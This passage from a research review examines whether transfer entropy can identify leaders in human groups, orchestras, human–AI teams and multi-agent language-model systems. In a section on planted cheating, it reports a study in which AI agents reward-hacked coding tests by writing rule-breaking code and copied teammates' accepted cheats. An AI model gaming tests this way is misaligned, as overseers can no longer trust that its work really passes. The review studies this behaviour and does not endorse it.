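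Trendafilov and colleagues identified roles from a graph of how net transfer entropy varied across each pair's trials. In the first experiment, 13 of the 50 pairs seemed to have a fairly consistent leader. In the second, five of the 24 pairs seemed to keep the same leader after swapping seats. The swap was a sensible precaution because the ball always passed one seat before the other. But if the apparent leader in each seating were random, about half of the pairs would have the same one in both, so these five pairs are weak evidence of stable roles.

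A more basic problem is that the players' shared rhythm could produce transfer entropy without any influence between them. To keep the ball on the circle, the players had to move at the same tempo, a quarter of a cycle apart. Even if each player kept this rhythm and ignored the other, one player's speed of rotation would help predict the other's. A player's present speed doesn't show whether it is rising or falling, which leaves up to 1 bit of uncertainty about its next value. The partner's speed, a quarter of a cycle away, does show this. With a history length of one, transfer entropy could therefore approach 1 bit in both directions. A history of two steps would largely fix this, but the paper doesn't state the length used. Random pairings would not reveal the error, because players from different pairs don't stay a quarter of a cycle apart.

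This makes the link with performance hard to interpret. The combined transfer entropy in both directions rose over the early trials and levelled off at about 0.25 bits, which Trendafilov and colleagues describe as a learning effect. But players who improve at this task also get better at staying a quarter of a cycle apart, which could raise transfer entropy even if their influence on each other doesn't increase.

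The researchers also found that trials with a large difference in transfer entropy between the two directions usually had small tracking errors, while trials with little difference could go well or badly. They conclude that clearer roles eventually lead to better performance, although balanced pairs can also do well. An alternative explanation is that when a pair loses the rhythm, transfer entropy is low in both directions, so the difference must be small whatever the players' roles.

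The players' own reports gave little support to the roles. Only 18 per cent of players in the first experiment and 19 per cent in the second said they had led, and 9 and 17 per cent said their partner had. In the first experiment, the answers about who led correlated weakly with the direction of net transfer entropy over the last third of the trials (0.34, p < 0.02). In the second, that correlation was not significant, but ratings of how much the partner had helped correlated negatively with the direction of net transfer entropy (−0.44, p < 0.04). Each experiment asked three questions, and neither of these two correlations would remain significant after a standard correction for six tests.

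People may find it easier to notice who moves first. In *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* (2026), one partner started the movement significantly more often than the other in 17 of 22 pairs, when chance would produce about one such pair. These leaders also reported a stronger sense of agency than their followers, so the reports matched the measured roles. The analysis was exploratory, and starting a movement is only one kind of leading.

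### Search-and-rescue teams

*Speed, slope, and synchrony* used an algorithm to "elect" leaders from the GPS tracks of 18 searchers in six teams who swept the ground in Virginia. For each pair of teammates, the algorithm compared the distance each had covered over time and gave a vote to the one who tended to be ahead. If the two were within a second of each other, the vote went to whoever was ahead at least 51 per cent of the time. The person with the most votes became the leader. This procedure will find a leader in almost any team, and the study did not compare the result with who was actually in charge.

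The researchers then calculated transfer entropy from each leader's walking speed to each follower's. They used a KSG estimator with two neighbours and took the lags from the correlation between the two speeds. For the baseline, they cut the leader's series into 60-second blocks and shuffled the blocks 1,000 times. Transfer entropy was positive in four of the six teams and negligible in the other two.

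They did not calculate transfer entropy from followers to leaders. In the four positive teams, the followers' speeds may have predicted the leader's speed just as well or better. The result shows that teammates' speeds were linked in most teams, but it does not confirm that the elected leaders were leading.

Terrain could also explain the link. The study's fitted curves imply that a 20 per cent gradient roughly halves a searcher's speed, uphill or downhill. Teammates were typically about 17 metres apart and often crossed similar ground at nearly the same time. At the typical sweeping speed of 0.39 metres a second, a searcher who is 80 centimetres further along reaches a slope about two seconds earlier, which matches the median lag between teammates' speeds. The algorithm favoured whoever was further along, so it would tend to choose the person whose speed changed first, even if nobody was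 following anyone.

Shuffling the blocks, like shifting a bat's track in time, does not control for shared surroundings. The researchers had slope data for every track, so they could have conditioned transfer entropy on slope. But that would not control for other common causes, such as thick undergrowth or a radio message telling the whole team to stop.

### Who steers a group towards synchrony

Two experiments reported in 2021 tested whether a leader helps the members of a larger group synchronise their movements. In the first, four groups of seven people swung pendulums by hand and tried to synchronise them. In the second, each person in two groups of six moved a finger to control a ball on a screen, while barriers and headphones prevented any other contact. The researchers varied whose movements each person could see.

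They measured influence by causation entropy, calculated from each person's phase. They scored each person by the total causation entropy from that person to the others minus the total from the others to that person, conditioning on the rest of the group. Separately, they ranked people by how far ahead each person was in the swing.

One of three patterns appeared in 62.5 per cent of trials in each experiment. The most influential person was furthest ahead, the most influential person was furthest behind, or the people at the front and back had similarly high influence. Groups were better synchronised in these trials. On a scale from 0 to 1, synchrony averaged 0.73 with a pattern and 0.60 without one in the first experiment, and 0.68 and 0.55 in the second.

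The researchers set the chance level too low. For groups of seven, they expected a pattern in 28.6 per cent of trials, which is the two-in-seven probability that the most influential person happens to be either first or last. This figure leaves out the shared pattern, which made up about 23 per cent of cases. Without that pattern, the total falls to roughly 40 per cent, much closer to the expected 28.6. Each pendulum trial also produced only 600 samples per person, which is very few for an analysis that may condition on several other people.

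The link with synchrony doesn't show that leadership caused it, because leadership patterns were more common when everyone could see everyone else or one central person, and these arrangements also help groups to synchronise. Synchrony can also differ between tasks without a detectable difference in leadership. In *A Bayesian Dynamical System Model of Joint Action and Interpersonal Coordination* (2025), pairs' eye movements were more synchronised when they planned a route together than when they searched for something, but Granger causality showed no significant difference in leading and following between the two tasks (p = 0.27).

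Nobody knew independently who was leading the 2021 groups, but the restricted views could have provided a partial check on the measure. When the others could see only the central person, they could not respond directly to each other by sight. Any direct visual influence the measure found between two of them would be false, so counting such links would give an estimate of its error rate.

### Formal leaders in music

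Orchestras and quartets have formal leaders, so researchers can compare each musician's role with their measured influence. Most of this work uses Granger causality or lagged correlation.

D'Ausilio, Badino and colleagues (2012), in *Leadership in Orchestra Emerges from the Causal Relationships of Movement Kinematics*, recorded conductors and violinists performing Mozart. Experts rated the playing more highly as the conductor's influence on the violinists rose and the violinists' coordination with each other fell. The ratings were independent of the movement analysis, but they measured musical quality, not who followed whom. Musicians' movements also have a common cause in their shared score and rehearsed interpretation, which *Leadership dynamics in musical groups* (2024) describes as part of how musicians stay together.

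*Body sway reflects leadership in joint music performance* (2017) deals with this problem better. In this experiment with string quartets, the researchers chose which musician would lead and did not tell the others who it was. The assigned leaders' body sway influenced the other players more than the followers' sway did, as measured by Granger causality, and the effect was stronger when the players could see each other. Medical Xpress' *String quartets become guinea pigs for a social interaction study* (2017) quotes the researchers' conclusion that assigned roles and visibility together affected how the players coordinated. Because the researchers changed the leader, a shared score alone is unlikely to explain the leaders' greater influence.

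This is the best evidence here that movement can reveal a human leader, but it is an average, so it does not show how often the method would pick the right musician. Leaders may also move differently once they know their role. *Follow the sound of my violin* (2022) notes that assigned quartet leaders tend to exaggerate their bow movements. Larger movements are easier to distinguish from recording noise, which could raise a leader's score even if the other musicians don't respond more strongly.

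The formal leader does not always lead in every respect. Timmers, Endo and colleagues (2014), in *Synchronization and leadership in string quartet performance*, used lagged correlation on the timing of beats in a Haydn quartet. The timing of the first violin, traditionally the leader, depended on the cello's, and the viola's depended on the first violin's. But bow speeds just before the opening note showed the first violin leading. When the players described each other, they said the first violin led, but their descriptions of whom they themselves followed were closer to the measured timing. The first violin may well have started the piece and then followed the cello's beat.

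In *Sensorimotor communication*, Badino and colleagues introduced disturbances designed to make information pass only from a quartet's leader to the other players. More surprisingly, the leader's measured influence fell, although the disturbances should have raised it. The researchers conclude that effective leadership may depend on sharing information beforehand. Another possible explanation is that the other players followed the leader in a way the analysis did not detect.

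None of these results proves that a measure misidentified the leader. That would take independent evidence of whose behaviour changed whose, and a measure that contradicted it. Badino and colleagues come closest, but they found a drop in the leader's influence, and the other players may really have followed less. In the Haydn quartet, the first violin's title doesn't prove that the cello was following. The leader labels in the tapping, tilting and search-and-rescue studies are unverified.

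### Anticipation, adaptation and speech

Recent experiments with assigned roles could provide a proper test of whether transfer entropy identifies leaders. In *Action-related brain dynamics during leader–follower coordination*, Ruuskanen, Avendano-Diaz and colleagues (2026) recorded hand acceleration and brain activity in 16 pairs playing a mirror game, in which one person led and the other followed. Followers' activity in visual areas was more closely tied to the movements than leaders' was, which suggests that followers relied more on watching. Calculating transfer entropy from the hand recordings, without using the assigned roles, and then comparing the results with those roles would show how often it correctly identifies the leader.

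An assigned leader may still respond to the follower. *Analyzing gaze and hand movement patterns in leader-follower interactions* (2026) describes a game in which partners alternated between the two roles. The follower's plans depended on what the leader did, but the leader could also anticipate the follower's next move. People also anticipated a machine in *Plasticity in leader–follower roles in human teams* (2017), where they tended to move ahead of a virtual partner that usually followed. A leader who slows down so that a partner can keep up is also influenced by that partner. Transfer entropy would then correctly detect influence from follower to leader, even though the experimenter had assigned the roles the other way round.

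Speech can reverse the apparent direction of influence. Suppose the person in charge of a search team tells a colleague to check a gully, then walks after them. A researcher who applies transfer entropy to the GPS tracks, without a recording of the order, will probably identify the colleague as the leader because the colleague moved first, even though the person in charge decided where to go.

This distinction matters in assisted typing, where a helper supports someone who has difficulty speaking and it may be unclear who is composing the words. Torres (2026), in *Motoric signatures to detect original authorship versus cognitive effort*, studied one autistic man and his mother, his usual helper. In one task, he typed with his hand resting on hers. Sensors recorded how fast his hand and her wrist rotated, and transfer entropy showed his hand leading at lags of 100 and 200 milliseconds. Torres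 uses this result and several other measures to assess the man's agency while typing.

The same lead appeared when he typed without his mother's hand under his, so it is not specific to guided typing. Torres also does not describe any surrogate data for these values. Even a reliable lead would show only whose hand moved first. A helper could suggest a letter with a word, a glance or slight pressure, and the typer's hand could still move before the helper's wrist.

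A more direct test is to show the typer something that the helper hasn't seen and ask what it was. In controlled tests like this in the 1990s, typed messages usually reflected what the helper knew. Those results don't settle the case of this man, who can also type independently, but he could take the same test.

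## Finding who steers when people work with machines

When one partner is a machine, researchers can set its behaviour in advance, as they did with the replicas shown to fish. They can then check whether a measure of influence gives the correct direction. Few studies with people have done this.

### A boat game with a programmed partner

The closest precedent is *Plasticity in leader–follower roles in human teams*. At a stand beside the Gowanus Canal in Brooklyn, 40 people each spent up to five minutes steering a boat along an on-screen map of the canal. The map had 20 locations, each with a photograph. The first partner to reach a location described objects in the photograph, and the second checked the description. The two partners' goal was to describe and check as many photographs as possible.

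Participants worked with a program that they believed was another person. The researchers counted describing as leading and checking as following. When both tasks were available, one version of the program chose to describe with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.1. People followed more in their choice of task when the program mostly led (p = 0.001), but led only weakly when it mostly followed (p = 0.104). The second version often ran out of descriptions to check, so it followed less than the researchers intended.

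The researchers calculated transfer entropy from the boats' movements, coded 60 times a second as left, right or stationary:

| Transfer entropy (bits) | Partner mostly led | Partner mostly followed | p-value for difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human to partner | 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.105 |
| Partner to human | 0.015 | 0.011 | 0.042 |

Transfer entropy from the partner was therefore higher in the group where people followed their partner more when choosing tasks. In that group, net transfer entropy also went from partner to human (p = 0.026).

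The values from human to partner are harder to explain. They were at least 80 per cent as large as those in the other direction, even though the program did not respond to the person's movements in real time and changed course only when the person reached its target location first. Some of this transfer is probably false, perhaps because both boats started together and travelled between the same locations. The researchers simulated 1,000 sessions between two programs and found no significant net transfer, but this check cannot detect false transfer that is equal in both directions, because such transfer also gives a net value of zero.

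The researchers also tried 59 time spacings for the past states and kept the one with the largest net effect in each condition. The p-values do not account for this search, so the evidence is modest. The researchers had fixed the program's tendency to lead in choosing tasks, but transfer entropy measured movement, so this was only a partial test with a known leader.

The program has little in common with a current AI assistant. It chose between two tasks with a fixed probability, learned nothing about its partner and could not communicate. An assistant reads what the user writes, adapts to it and can suggest options the user has not considered. People may also respond differently when they know their partner is a machine.

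### Recent studies of robots and shared writing

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Influential Actions in Human-Robot Interactions*, measured transfer entropy from a robot's movements to its distance from the person talking to it. Transfer entropy was highest around the moments when the robot stopped approaching or began to back away. The data covered six people and about 15 minutes in total. A human operator controlled the robot and may have been responding to the person, but the researchers calculated transfer only from robot to person.

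A study with 26 people came closer to setting the direction of influence in advance. In *Influence-Based Reward Modulation for Implicit Communication in Human-Robot Interaction*, Jiang, Croft and Burke (2024) trained programs to play a game in which two players approach each other along a corridor, each with a secret goal of meeting or passing. One program earned extra reward when the other player's past moves had more influence on its own next move, as measured by transfer entropy, while another lost reward for this. The researchers thus controlled how strongly a person could influence the program. When their goals matched, people succeeded more often with the responsive program than with the unresponsive one (p = 0.022). The study mainly measured success in the game, but the recorded moves could also be used to test whether transfer entropy can tell the programs apart.

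In *Directional Alignment and Narrative Agency in Human-LLM Co-Writing*, Fundal and Bizzoni (2026) analysed 87 stories that people wrote in alternating turns with a language model. They used a second language model to measure how much each turn helped to predict the next. The person's turn reduced uncertainty about the co-writing model's reply by 1.03 bits per token (a word or part of a word), compared with 0.68 bits in the other direction. They conclude that people drove the stories.

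That may be right, but this calculation does not subtract what the writer's own earlier turns already predict, so it is closer to lagged mutual information than to transfer entropy. A language model may also predict another model's replies more easily than a person's. The study had no pairs of human writers for comparison and no independent measure of who was leading.

*Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (Goodall, Luppi and Mediano, 2026) accounts for the speaker's own earlier messages. A language model predicts each message twice, once with the partner's earlier messages visible and once with them hidden. The improvement in prediction when they are visible is the transfer entropy. The method was tested on 300 conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to donate to charity. Transfer averaged 1.70 bits per token from the persuader to the other person and 0.05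 bits in the other direction, and the persuader's value was higher in 98 per cent of conversations.

This matches the known roles, but it doesn't show that the persuaders changed anyone's mind. A question makes its answer easier to predict, even if the person answering has already decided. Transfer was lower when persuaders told personal stories, but Goodall and colleagues do not take this as a sign that the stories failed to persuade. They suggest using the measure on human–AI collaboration but have not tested it there.

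As of December 2026, no published study appears to have fixed who led a human–AI group and then tested whether transfer entropy identified that leader.

### Leaders in groups of language models

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) used related measures to study groups of ten language-model agents. Each agent proposed a number, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not see each other's guesses, and after each round they all received the same feedback, "too high" or "too low". Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts. The guesses of three agents together predicted the group's next error better than the baseline did, but only with the prompt that gave each agent a persona and asked it to consider what the others might do.

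Because the experiment varied the prompt, it shows that the prompt changed how the agents coordinated, but it doesn't identify a leader. All ten agents responded to the same feedback, a common cause, and could affect one another only by changing the total. Riedl claims no causal direction beyond the order in time. A researcher could test whether a particular agent had influence by replacing its guess and watching how the others' next guesses changed.

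Some methods assign influence to individual agents. *CASPIAN* (2026) calculates conditional transfer entropy from records of agents' messages, shared memory and tool use, but it uses "influence" to mean only that one agent's past helps to predict another's behaviour. *Emergence of Hierarchies in Multi-Agent Self-Organizing Systems Pursuing a Joint Objective* (2025) calculates how much each agent's action would change if another agent's state changed slightly, and ranks an agent as a leader if the others depend on it more than it depends on them. This more direct measure requires access to the agents' programs, so it cannot be calculated for the human member of a team.

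Experimenters can also start agents from different positions and see which one the group adopts. Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is the Influencer?*, mixed three language models from the same family in groups of 24 agents. They filled each agent's memory with a meaningless label specific to its model, then had the agents exchange labels until they agreed on one. In all seven families tested, groups agreed most often on the strongest model's label. Groups that mixed only two models agreed on the larger model's label 67 to 83 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance.

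Minegishi and colleagues argue that stronger models keep more consistently to the label most common in their memory. Such models resemble the leaders in the simulated swarms, which stood out because they responded little to others. Researchers could also check transfer entropy results against the label that wins.

Li, Huo and Johnson (2026), in *Interaction Creates Dynamical AI Behavior Absent in Isolation*, let messages pass in only one direction between two copies of GPT-2, an early and very small language model. The receiver produced one category of output in about 25 per cent of rounds, while the sender and copies running alone produced it in about 4 per cent. Pre-recorded messages had a similar effect on the receiver.

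Transfer entropy could easily miss this influence. If an analyst recorded only whether each message belonged to that category, the sender's series would hardly vary. With a history length of one, transfer entropy could not exceed the entropy of that series, which would be about 0.24 bits. The result might well be close to zero, because the sender changed the receiver's behaviour without producing much of that category itself. Comparing runs with and without the link shows the influence directly.

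### What changes with an AI assistant

Movement is easy to record as a regular series, but a conversation consists of separate messages of very different lengths. Sorting messages into a few types, such as questions and instructions, loses most of their content. Using the full wording keeps the content but gives long replies much more weight than short ones, even though a short reply can decide what happens, as when a user answers "no" to an assistant that asks whether to delete a file.

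Conversations also provide few samples. *What Changes When the Interlocutor Is an AI?* (2026) reports that language learners' spoken dialogues averaged 22.2 turns with an AI and 66.5 with another person. If each side takes 11 of the 22 turns, the transfer entropy estimate has an expected bias of about 0.13 bits, even with only two possible states per turn. Pooling many conversations provides more samples but hides differences between users and changes of leader. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026) describes control as shifting between person and chatbot from turn to turn.

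The order of turns is also a poor guide to who leads. Of the student conversations analysed in *Human-AI collaboration or obedient and often clueless AI* (2025), 84 per cent opened with an instruction from the student. An analyst who assumed that whoever acted first was the leader would nearly always choose the human, even if the assistant then made most of the decisions.

An assistant may also appear to lead when it only predicts what the user is about to do. It might suggest a sentence just before the user would have written it, like the observer who announced another person's choices in advance. The shared task can be a common cause of what both do. If a programmer and an assistant work from the same error message, both may reach the same fix independently, but the assistant will usually propose it first and so seem to have influenced the programmer.

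An assistant can also steer by choosing which options to show. Suppose it always lists hotels A and B and leaves out C, which the user would have preferred. The user chooses freely between A and B, and C never appears in the record. Because the assistant's list never varies, transfer entropy from the list to the user's choice is zero.

### Randomising the recommendation

A researcher can avoid many of these problems by deciding at random what the assistant recommends. Suppose half the users see a recommendation for A and half see one for B. If 70 per cent of those shown A choose A, compared with 40 per cent of those shown B, then recommending A instead of B raises the share choosing A by 30 percentage points. Neither the users' preferences nor the task can explain the difference, because neither affected which recommendation they saw.

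The same result can be expressed in bits. Overall, 55 per cent of users choose A, so the uncertainty about a choice is 0.993 bits. Once the recommendation is known, the average uncertainty is 0.926 bits:

H(choice) − H(choice | recommendation) = 0.993 − 0.926 ≈ 0.07 bits

This equals the transfer entropy from recommendation to choice if each user makes one choice and has no recorded past. The value looks small for a 30-point effect, but it can be much larger even when recommendations have no effect on choices. For example, suppose users are evenly split between A and B, and an assistant recommends the option it expects each user to choose and is right 90% of the time. Even if users ignore the recommendations, each one still provides 0.53 bits of information about the user's choice.

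The number of bits also depends on how often each recommendation appears. If the assistant recommended A to 95 per cent of users and they responded as before, the effect would still be 30 points, but the information would fall to about 0.01 bits. For a decision like this, the difference in percentage points is easier to interpret.

With 100 users in each group, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 17 to 43 points. A third group with no recommendation would show what people choose unaided. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) describes a pension experiment in which people chose investments, saw an AI recommendation and could then revise their choice. This design shows who changed their mind, but some might have done so without seeing the recommendation, if given a second chance.

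Asking users whether an assistant influenced them is a poor substitute for measuring its influence. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an AI gave every user the same recommendation but adapted its arguments to some users' circumstances. Of those users, 59.2 per cent reconsidered, compared with 35.0 per cent of the others, yet the two groups' ratings of the AI did not detectably differ. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports the opposite pattern. Some of its 572 participants acted as advisors, while the others decided how to split money they might win. People preferred the AI's advice to a person's, but neither changed their decisions.

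Researchers can test influence from human to AI in a similar way. They can rerun a conversation with an AI from the same point, which they can't do with an animal or a person. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) describes rewriting messages that people had sent to an assistant helping them play a board game, while keeping the rest of the conversation and the board position the same. When the researchers turned a message into a direct request for the next move, the assistant gave more direct answers. The result was consistent across four assistant models, but it applies only to the immediate reply.

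### Planted cheating among AI agents

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) used interventions of this kind with groups of AI agents. The agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test that only rule-breaking code could pass. They could also open a record of their teammates' code. Vaid changed that record to measure how one agent's cheating affected another's.

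Adding one accepted cheat to the record raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9 to 86 per cent. If both versions of the record were equally common, this would amount to 0.49 bits, compared with 0.07 in the recommendation example. In another experiment, adding a one-line note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 per cent, even though the cheating code was unchanged.

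The experiments also show how a common cause could look like influence. In teams that started with an empty record, 33 per cent of agents cheated in the first round, before they could have seen a teammate do it. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of 68 agents working alone with that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and no such sentence. An analyst who had only a record of who cheated and when could conclude that the early cheaters had influenced the later ones, when all of them had read the same instructions.

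Vaid also planted one cheater in each of several networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw six neighbours' work. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. This comparison is weaker evidence of influence than the planted records, because Vaid did not assign which of the other agents would cheat. Neighbours also worked on the same problem, and the choice of problem greatly affected how many agents cheated. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rules.

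Influence also depended on the follower. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and never copied it. A measured effect therefore applies to a particular pairing of leader and follower, and an assistant's recommendation may affect one group of users differently from another.

### A procedure for human–AI teams

A study of who steers a human–AI team should begin with one decision, such as which of two designs the team adopts. Either option must be acceptable, because some users will receive a recommendation that the assistant would not otherwise have made. The researcher can then work through these steps:

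| Step | What the result can show |
|---|---|
| 1. Record the options, messages and choices in order | Who proposed what, and who acted first |
| 2. Calculate transfer entropy both ways, using surrogates and including the state of the task | Whether one side's past helps to predict what the other does next |
| 3. Randomise the recommendation, with a third group that receives none | How much the recommendation changes people's choices on average |
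| 4. Randomise which options the assistant shows | Whether leaving an option out changes the decision |
| 5. Rewrite the user's message and rerun the assistant from the same point | How much the user's wording changes the assistant's next reply |
| 6. Randomly assign the person and the assistant to favour the same design or different ones | Which side prevails more often when they disagree |
| 7. Compare the direction found in step 2 with the result of step 6 across many teams | How often transfer entropy identifies the side with more influence on this decision |

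Step 6 is needed because steps 3 and 5 measure different outcomes. Researchers cannot directly compare a 30-point change in people's choices with a change in the wording of an assistant's reply. In step 6, both sides try to influence the same design, so the researcher can see whose preference the team adopts. A researcher who has only an existing chat log must stop at step 2, and can report whether one side's behavior predicts the other's but not who was steering.
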